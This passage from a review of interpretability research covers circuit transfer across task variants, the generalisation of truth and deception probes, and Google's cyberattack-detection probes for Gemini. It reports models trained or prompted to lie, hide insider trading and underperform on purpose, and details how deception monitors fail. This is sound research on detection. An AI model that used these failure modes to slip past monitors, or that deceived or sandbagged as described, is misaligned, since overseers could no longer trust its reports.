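If a circuit fails on a variant, an obvious remedy is to add the variant's prompts to the discovery data. Rai and colleagues tested a more extreme version by mixing prompts from two tasks. They found three circuits in Llama, one using arithmetic prompts, one using entity-binding prompts and one using an even mixture, with the same total number of prompts each time.

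| Circuit discovered on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither separate circuit works on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. The mixed circuit is largely a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

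This happens because EAP-IG averages each connection's score over all the prompts. Suppose a connection scores 10 on every arithmetic prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt. Its average over the mixture is 5, so it ranks well above a connection that scores 1 on every prompt. Llama has roughly a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 50,000 and can include many that matter for only one of the tasks.

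A circuit can score well on a task that makes up less than half of its discovery prompts. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found using only sequence-completion prompts scored −0.47 on indirect object identification (IOI). When IOI made up 30% of the discovery prompts, the circuit scored 88% as high on IOI as the dedicated IOI circuit, and at 40% the two scores were equal.

The effect appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. With the cruder EAP, it appeared in seven of nine. One exception was arithmetic and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but 0.08 on entity binding.

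The combined circuit would pass a held-out test on a fresh sample of the mixture, so the test would not reveal the problem. The same could happen within a single task if the model handles two forms of it differently. Adding variants to the discovery data can therefore make a circuit more faithful without showing that the model has one mechanism for every variant.

### Grouping prompts before looking for a circuit

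Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups first and finding a circuit for each. Their method works in four steps:

1. Compute the importance of every connection on each prompt separately, and keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total.
2. Compress the resulting list for each prompt to 20 numbers.
3. Sort the prompts into clusters with similar numbers.
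4. Run an ordinary discovery method on each cluster.

The clusters separated different tasks perfectly without using task labels. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had not transferred in either direction, all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. However, only four of the seven pairs produced circuits that were each clearly faithful to a different variant, compared with two pairs for random groups. For variants whose circuits transferred in one or both directions, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

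For variants of one task, the researchers also had to set the number of clusters to the number of variants. Someone who doesn't know how many mechanisms to expect would need another way to choose the number of clusters.

Held-out testing is also difficult because there is no settled rule for assigning a new prompt to a group. If researchers run every circuit on a test prompt and keep the best score, they have used that prompt to select a circuit, so it is no longer held out. They need to choose the assignment rule before they see any scores.

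### Changing the words but not the form

Wu and colleagues compared prompts and found that models rely on different connections for different templates of the same task. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

Circuits with different connections can still use the same mechanism, as Makou and colleagues showed with 75 circuits for copying common and rare words in five Pythia models. Every copying prompt had the same 21-token pattern: five words, a target word to copy, ten distractors, and the first five words again.

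In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency groups had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for circuits from the same group, so most of the difference between circuits is unrelated to word frequency. The circuits were right on 88% of prompts from their own group and 86% of prompts from other groups.

Makou and colleagues added one group's extra connections to a core common to all groups. Depending on the model, accuracy on the other groups rose 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the group that supplied the connections. If the extra connections were specialised, most of the improvement should have stayed within that group.

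In another experiment, the researchers copied activations at the final token from one prompt into the model's run on another. In the four larger models, the output changed to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the two prompts came from the same frequency group. This is good evidence that the models represent the answer the same way for common and rare words, but weaker evidence that they find it the same way, because copying worked best in later layers, where the model may already have found the answer.

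The scoring method can hide differences between circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the core common to all groups got about 12% of prompts right when Makou and colleagues kept only the core's connections, and about 97% when they kept whole components with all their outgoing connections. The difference they report, of up to 85 percentage points, therefore applies to this common core, not to a complete circuit.

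Scoring whole components can make a transfer test too easy, because it restores connections that the discovery method rejected. Similarly, in Nainani and colleagues' work on IOI variants, all three circuits contain the same heads, so only a comparison of connections can distinguish them.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Rai and colleagues found that most pairs of variants fail to transfer in at least one direction, whereas Makou and colleagues found broad transfer. The results differ mainly because Makou and colleagues mostly changed the words in a fixed pattern, while Rai and colleagues changed the number of items, their order, the position of the answer or the type of label. On sequence completion, the task closest to Makou and colleagues' copying task, all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions.

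The studies also measure transfer differently. In a side experiment on Pythia-160M, Makou and colleagues did change the prompt's form by removing the ten distractors. The table shows each circuit's accuracy on both kinds of prompt.

| | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found without distractors | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit found with distractors | 88.9% | 92.4% |
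| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

Makou and colleagues compare each circuit's score on the two kinds of prompt. The circuits lose 2.3 and 3.5 percentage points on the unfamiliar kind and keep about 97% of their accuracy on average, which looks like successful transfer.

Rai and colleagues would compare the two circuits on the same prompts. The circuit found with distractors is better than the one found without them by 12 percentage points on prompts with distractors and by 6.2 points on prompts without them. Under their rule, they would probably classify this pair as one-way transfer.

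The second comparison is more informative here because the two kinds of prompt differ in difficulty. The full model does about 10 points better with distractors, which partly hides the first circuit's loss. That circuit recovers 94% of the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt, without distractors, but only 81% on prompts with them.

The frequency experiments show a similar asymmetry. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, but circuits found with more common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words have more connections, including most of the connections in the other circuits. In their second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five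 models.

Accuracy is also a less strict test than faithfulness. The original IOI circuit is nearly always right on the prompts that repeat "Mary", so accuracy alone would suggest that it transfers very well, but the score gap shows that it doesn't behave like the model.

The two studies are therefore compatible. A failed transfer shows that a particular circuit does not adequately explain the variant, but the model may still use the same mechanism, because the discovery method may have left out connections that both variants need. Researchers could test this by applying Makou and colleagues' methods to Rai and colleagues' variants. If adding one variant's extra connections to a common core helped both variants equally, the failure would probably be due to an incomplete circuit.

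### Why overlap can't replace a transfer test

Comparing two circuits' lists of connections is much quicker than running each circuit on the other's prompts. Hanna and colleagues tested whether the overlap between circuits predicts how well they transfer to each other's tasks, using nine tasks in GPT-2 small. The correlation between overlap and transfer was 0.86 for components and 0.83 for connections. But much of this agreement comes from easy cases, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits usually do.

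Moderate overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether each would work on the other's task. One task is to name the country that a capital belongs to, and another is to name the category of an object, such as "gems" for diamonds. The Jaccard index between the components of the two circuits was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so no formula based on it could predict both results.

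Rai and colleagues' variants show the same limitation. The median Jaccard index between two circuits' connections was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an index of only 0.58, so it is hard to tell a different mechanism from ordinary variation with this measure.

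The following cases show how far apart overlap and transfer can be:

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Result of the transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| IOI with "Mary" once and three times, GPT-2 small | All heads | The first circuit scores 2.586 on the second task |
| Capitals and categories, GPT-2 small | 0.58 of components | 0.61 in one direction, 0.2 in the other |
| Copying with words of different frequency, Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 of connections | 86% accuracy, compared with 88% on the circuit's own group |
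| IOI with names and with letters, GPT-2 small | 0.30 of connections | Fails in both directions |

Overlap counts every connection equally, although some matter far more than others. Hanna and colleagues note that the connection from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial. Two circuits could overlap almost completely, but only the one that includes this connection would work.

The same component can also do different things on different prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. For each important attention head, they looked for the signals that make it attend to a particular token, where a signal is an earlier component's output along one direction. They removed signals one by one until the head's attention fell below a threshold.

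In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed clusters that depended strongly on the order of the names, in line with the results of Nainani and colleagues and of Rai and colleagues. In Pythia-160M, the clusters depended on smaller changes in wording. Heads received different signals in different clusters, even when they had the same general role. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the model often used the same components with signals specific to each language. These differences would not appear in a list of shared heads.

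## Does probe accuracy carry over to new datasets?

A probe that works on one dataset may not work on another, just as a circuit discovered on one form of a task may not work on another form. Probes are usually tested on a random split of a single dataset, which is easier than testing them on a different dataset. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on probes that detect lies by Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. They trained a separate probe on each of six datasets. The average AUROC was 0.983 on a probe's own dataset and 0.732 on the other five. In 6 of the 30 transfers, the AUROC was below 0.5, which means the probe tended to rank honest answers above lies on the new dataset.

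Truth probes predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and deception probes predict whether the model is misleading someone. They make a good test case because developers hope to use them to monitor models, and the lies that matter in practice may differ greatly from the training examples.

How much accuracy a probe loses on a new dataset depends on what changes between the datasets. *Rift* (2026) reports AUROCs of up to 1.000 for probes transferred between lies about geography, science and history. But every prompt for a lie used the same template, an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probes could have detected the prompt format rather than the lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) is more encouraging. Probes trained on what it calls contextual falsehoods also detected introspective ones, in which a model misreports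 something about itself. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest.

### Negated statements

Researchers trained early truth probes on simple statements such as "Paris is in France". Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes failed on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France" (recounted in Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*). Bürger and colleagues (2024) traced the failure to a second direction in the activations, which tracks truth in affirmative statements but responds differently to negated ones.

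The second direction is a confounder, like confident wording in the earlier truth-probe example. It coincides with truth throughout an affirmative dataset, so we can't tell from a random split which of the two a probe uses. If the second direction reverses in negated statements, a probe that relies mainly on it will classify the false statement "Paris is not in France" as true. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two directions.

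Ying and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others. Probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred much better.

### One truth direction or several?

Researchers took the failures as evidence that language models have several separate representations of truth. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement:

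- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (inferences such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

Each kind has about 1,200 statements, except the ethical kind, which has 4,000. Ying and colleagues added two datasets of lies. In the sycophantic one, the model changes its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the expectation-inverted one, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. They also used existing tests in which a model hides insider trading, deliberately underperforms, or lies in a role-play.

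Within each domain, the probes had AUROCs above 0.95 under five-fold cross-validation. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two datasets of lies. The worst transfer was from expectation-inverted lies to ordinary statements, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

That low score partly reflects the labels. In the expectation-inverted data, the user expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies. A probe that learned literal truth from these labels would classify ordinary statements backwards and score close to 0. This probe scored 0.28, so it seems to have learned something related to literal truth, with the sign reversed.

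How well a probe carries over to new datasets also depends on the model's later training. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B, before its training as a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer from the directions of the probes. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variance in transfer scores, but a version weighted by the covariance of the test activations, Σ, explained 98%:

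w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Two probes' outputs on the test data can be strongly correlated even when the cosine similarity of their weights is negative. Suppose the activations have just two dimensions, uncorrelated and with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite. But their outputs have a correlation of (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because the dimension on which they disagree hardly varies. This correlation helps to explain transfer, but it can't replace a transfer test. Computing it requires a second probe trained on labelled examples from the target dataset, and the first probe can be scored directly on those same examples.

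### Training on every domain at once

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. On every domain, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single domain. A single linear direction can therefore separate honest from dishonest examples in all these datasets, including the two on which the other probes failed. So a probe can fail to transfer even when the model has a shared direction, because the probe may have found a different direction that fits its own dataset equally well.

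The result doesn't show that the joint probe would work on a new kind of lie. Every domain in the test was also in the training data, so cross-validation again measured performance on new examples from the same domains. Testing transfer would mean leaving out a whole domain, such as sycophantic lies, training on the rest, and scoring the probe on the omitted domain.

This result also does not show that the model itself uses one general representation of truth. The joint probe might be adding together several narrow signals, a possibility Ying and colleagues raise. Similarly, a circuit discovered on a mixture of arithmetic and entity binding combined two separate circuits. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues moved the activations along each direction and measured how much the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones changed. Directions from single domains increased this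 preference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. However, the test used only factual questions, which probably favours directions learned from factual statements.

They also removed the most general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. Activations can thus contain both general and narrow truth directions, and probes that use either kind will score high on a random split of one dataset.

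Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe by how well probes transferred among the five kinds of statement, which slightly favours the probes on those statements. They did not use the two datasets of lies for this choice.

### Where the 2025 deception probes failed

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes outside the training data, on a model concealing insider trading and on a model underperforming in safety evaluations (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). Jayabahu reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 (*The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026).

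von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested these and other probes on a model playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, with a true answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the character for each question. In the original conversations, the system prompt (the instructions at the start) gives away which answer is which. They therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

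The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the true answer breaks an instruction. For example, the model is asked to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". All figures are AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
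| 2025 probe trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Probe trained on DolusChat, a large set of paired answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe's training data plausibly explain the fall from 0.862 to 0.438. Each factual statement appears twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Only the instruction differs between the two classes, so the probe can separate them without comparing true statements with false ones.

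Von Klinski and colleagues think many probes respond to whether an answer complies with instructions, but that can't be the whole explanation. The DolusChat probe does worst in the last column but barely changes when both answers come after the same character prompt, even though the true answer disobeys that prompt. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the last column's test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

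Al Zami and colleagues describe further failures on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers by four models. Probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions performed close to chance on most of its seven datasets at the benchmark's threshold. In the hardest dataset, a model lies by denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question it has answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset.

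Some of these failures may come from the test data. *Did you lie?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found Apollo-type probes weak on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but cautions that such results depend on the labels being correct. Models trained to lie for a test may not actually believe the opposite of what they say, and the paper found mislabelled examples in the benchmark's harm-pressure data, which include the lies about knowledge. This objection applies less to the character test, because von Klinski and colleagues asked the ordinary assistant each question five times and discarded those where its answer was wrong.

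### When the true answer is also the prescribed answer

Jayabahu built a simple game that isolates the problem of coinciding labels. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then someone asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
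| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model complies by telling the truth. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same in these conversations, so a probe trained to predict either one would use the same activations and labels and end up with the same weights. Even perfect accuracy on held-out ally conversations wouldn't show which of the two the probe tracks, and more ally conversations wouldn't help. With rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the secret bit, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer will rank the true bits in reverse.

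Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, truth probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The activations still encoded the secret bit, but a researcher who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model had erased or hidden it.

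The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples. Coinciding labels don't always make a probe fail, so we can't predict failure from the labels alone. A Llama-3.1-8B model and a Mistral-7B model learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on them.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond the game. The prompt states the secret bit, so a probe may just read a stored copy. In a harder version, the model has to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. In the later layers, probes trained on two wordings of that task scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two other wordings, but all four wordings involved the same comparison.

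### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

A probe that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, so an AUROC far below 0.5 is evidence that the probe's scores carry information but rank the conversations in the wrong order. Suppose two rival conversations with a bit of 1 get probe scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a bit of 0 get 0.3 and 0.9. Of the four ways to pair a 1 with a 0, only one (0.4 against 0.3) ranks the 1 higher, so the AUROC for the bit is 0.25. The prescribed answers are the opposite of the bits, so the same scores have an AUROC of 0.75 for the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs always add up to 1, so an AUROC of 0.006 for truth is an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

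Reversing the probe's sign would fix its score on rivals but usually ruin it on allies. Someone using the probe for monitoring wouldn't know in advance which sign to use.

Retraining a probe for each new condition creates a similar difficulty. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. A fixed probe, trained under one reference instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rivals under the other 14. Probes retrained on ally conversations under each instruction scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals. In the most extreme case, the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the retrained one 0.080, although both were perfect on held-out allies. The low score comes from the retrained probe and doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the bit.

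Retraining a probe sometimes works better than keeping the original. Probes trained with both allies and rivals on the version of the game that states the bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

AUROC measures only whether lies score above honest answers. To flag a lie, a monitor also needs a threshold, and all the scores can shift on new data. Suppose honest answers score between 0 and 4 on the original dataset and lies score between 6 and 10, so the researcher sets the threshold at 5. On a new dataset, honest answers score between −4 and 0 and lies score between 1 and 4. The AUROC is still a perfect 1, but the monitor flags none of the lies because they all score below the threshold.

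Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B and set the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. On lies about knowledge, the probe's AUROC was 0.936, but at that threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies.

The AUROC of 0.936 is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of these lies deny knowledge and few of the honest answers do. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues also scored 1,000 random directions, and 2.5% of them scored above 0.926. To control for wording, they compared only lies and honest answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these replies, the probe scored 0.779, and 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733.

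Resetting the threshold for each dataset only partly helps. When Al Zami and colleagues set it to flag 1% of a dataset's own honest answers, the probe caught 32% of lies on average, and the best of their other detectors caught 47%. AUROC can still be high in such cases because it compares every lie with every honest answer, whereas a strict threshold counts only lies that score above almost every honest answer. If half the lies score above all honest answers and the other half score above 90% of them, the AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, but a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers misses half the lies.

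### More varied training data

The simplest remedy is to train on more datasets. When Al Zami and colleagues trained on five of their six datasets and tested on the sixth, the average AUROC was 0.850, up from 0.732 with one training dataset. Unlike the joint training by Ying and colleagues, this tests transfer, because the test dataset was absent from training.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the system prompt used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in their scores. Choosing a single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the test results. On synthetic data where the kind of deception was known in advance, specialised probes often beat the standard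 one.

Varied training data helps most when it separates labels that used to coincide. Von Klinski and colleagues started with simple true and false statements, some of them negated, and added yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The true answer to these questions breaks the instruction, so a probe can't do well by detecting whether an answer follows it. The new probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt, compared with 0.885 for an earlier probe trained on a similar mix without these questions and with one topic fewer.

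The new probe's perfect score on the bracket test is weak evidence, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, because they designed the training data to remove that confounder. The character data are a better test because the researchers didn't train the probe on any characters, and they chose its layer using validation data from its own training set. But they designed the probe after studying how earlier probes failed on the same characters, which probably influenced the design. Testing the probe on new lies, collected after they had finalized it, would settle whether its accuracy carries over.

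### Examples the model wrote itself

For many training sets, researchers write the true and false statements themselves, rather than having the model generate them, and record the activations as the model reads them. Al Zami and colleagues cite evidence from Kirch and colleagues (2026) that training probes on such statements hurts transfer to new datasets.

They also compared a probe trained on prepared statements with honest and dishonest instructions to one trained on 3,285 answers that Llama had written itself, about half of them lies. Over five benchmark datasets, the second probe's average AUROC was higher by 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.086 to 0.113). Neither probe was trained on examples from these datasets, and the researchers had chosen the layer in advance. This is one of the better-supported improvements, but the two training sets also differ in the situations they describe,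 so authorship may not explain the whole gain. On another set of Llama's own lies, the probe trained on prepared statements already scored 0.971.

### Choosing a subspace

A probe might transfer better if it used only part of the activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play lies by Llama-3.1-8B. They rewrote the activations using 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations vary most, and looked for a small subset of them that would work on three other datasets.

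Yoo and Skapars' first method used labels from the target datasets to choose components. It repeatedly added whichever component most improved the score on the target, but always trained the probe on role-play. With 8 to 15 components, the probe did nearly as well on two of the targets as one trained directly on the target. This shows that a transferable subset exists, but they rightly treat the scores as an upper limit because the selection relied on target labels.

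The second method used no target data. A language model read the role-play examples at both extremes of each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top rating in two separate runs.

| Test dataset | All activations | Components rated by a language model | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
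| Report that hides insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The ratings recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading but only 25% on underperformance. On the third dataset, a follow-up question about insider trading, the original probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room for improvement. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help, which suggests that the probe relied mainly on features specific to role-play. These results come from one model and one source dataset.

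### Persona coordinates

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, instead derived the subspace from characters played by the model. They asked Llama 3.2 3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged each character's activations, found the main directions along which the averages differed, and trained probes using only the first three directions. Across ten deception and sycophancy datasets, transfer improved for most pairs of training and test datasets, especially where ordinary probes had done badly, but some probes scored lower on data from the dataset they were trained on.

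The characters don't come from any test dataset, which is a strength. But the charts of the improvements are labeled PC1 for deception and PC3 for sycophancy, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the researchers chose PC1 and PC3 by their test scores, the reported improvements will tend to be too large.

The method did not carry over to a larger model. When Al Zami and colleagues repeated it on Llama-3.3-70B, the three-direction probe had an average transfer score of 0.639, below the 0.732 of ordinary probes. A simpler version, which skips the probe and scores each answer along the line from the average honest character to the average deceptive one, reached 0.832. Adding ten characters who either deny knowledge they have or are honest about what they know raised this to 0.916. With the same additions, the simpler version beat ordinary probes by 0.094 in Mistral and 0.175 in Gemma,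 but did worse by 0.106 in Qwen.

Al Zami and colleagues added these characters because the original direction had ranked the benchmark's lies about knowledge in reverse, so that dataset influenced the remedy. Without it, the expanded direction scored 0.917, essentially the same as the 0.915 scored by an ordinary probe trained on the other datasets together. The choice of characters may not have mattered much either. When the researchers expanded other directions with randomly chosen characters, about one in six gained as much.

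They also scored the method themselves on datasets from a lie-detection competition, using a procedure fixed in advance. Over the eight datasets they could use, the expanded direction averaged 0.705 and an ordinary probe averaged 0.784, reversing the benchmark ranking. The main comparison left out the models' written reasoning, and including it raised the expanded direction's score to 0.799.

### Probes on SAE features

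Probes trained on SAE features might transfer well, because they could rely on a few meaningful features and ignore the rest. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They trained each logistic probe on only the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, using up to 128.

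To compare probing methods fairly, researchers picked the best probe for each dataset by its validation score and then measured it on separate test data. Adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. They then changed the test data for eight of the datasets, for instance by translating the sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic probes usually held up better than SAE probes on the changed data.

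One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant raised the score on the shifted data by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it, so the main problem was that the relevant features themselves didn't transfer.

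Kantamneni and colleagues disclose that they used test scores on the original datasets to choose the SAE and the number of features. This would tend to favour SAE probes, so it doesn't weaken the negative result. But they ran the experiments at the layer where ordinary probes did best, which may have favoured the ordinary probes.

How often SAE probes beat ordinary probes depends on how strong the ordinary probes are. SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets when they could use every token in the text and ordinary probes could use only the last one. Once the ordinary probes had a good way to use every token too, SAE probes won on only 8.7%.

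### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work led to probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Of the differences between the training data and new inputs, length hurt accuracy the most. The training prompts were short, but users can submit hundreds of thousands of tokens of code with a harmful request somewhere inside.

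A probe that averages over tokens will miss such a request. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +8 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each. The average is about −0.9995, almost the same as for harmless code. Using the highest token score instead would find the request, but any of the 900,000 harmless tokens could then cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues therefore averaged over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens that the probe learned to treat as important, and used the highest window average as the score.

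| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention (a learned weighted average) | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, but with the highest token scores | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

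The last probe did slightly better overall, but training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The window probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such attacks.

The test procedure was careful in most respects. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on validation data chosen to differ from the test data. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This selection lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points from replacing the averaging linear probe with the best design.

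However, they chose the window probe after comparing all the designs on the test data, so its reported error of 2.64% may be slightly too low. But selection can't account for the fall in missed long attacks from 99% to 3%, and how the probe works clearly explains the improvement.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs for low validation error. The resulting designs improved less on the test data than on the validation data. The researchers attribute part of the apparent early progress to lucky random starting points.

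## Can an internal explanation predict behaviour on unseen inputs?

The tests of circuits and probes described so far check whether a finding still holds on new inputs. A good explanation should also help researchers who have studied a network on familiar inputs predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that machine learning researchers call any output of a model a "prediction". In the scientific sense, a prediction is a claim about what should happen under stated conditions, and the result can count against the theory behind it.

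### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before they interpret them, for example by reducing hundreds of dimensions to two and plotting the result. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first posted in 2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues put the simplified activations back into the network and ran it. If the simplification keeps everything that affects the network's behaviour, the simplified network should behave like the original on new inputs too.

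In one study, researchers trained small transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to predict closing brackets whose opening partners were at least ten positions back. Each network had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer seemed to compute the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer used the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

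An attention head gives every token a query and a key, here vectors of 32 numbers, and attends most to the earlier tokens whose keys best match the current query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this matching in the second layer in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the keys and queries vary most, and the copy keeps only the first few.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each with the centre of its group.
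- One-hot attention leaves the keys and queries alone but gives all the attention to the single best match.

The first two methods depend on discovery data, in this case 1,000 training strings. The third needs no data.

The original networks were almost perfect on strings with new structures. A string's structure is the order of its opening and closing brackets, regardless of type. On strings nested up to 20 deep, the networks were right about 75% of the time. An SVD copy with four dimensions gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of strings with familiar structures, but agreed with it considerably less often on new structures. On the deeper strings, a copy with eight dimensions did worse than the original at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range.

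### Why a copy can do worse or better

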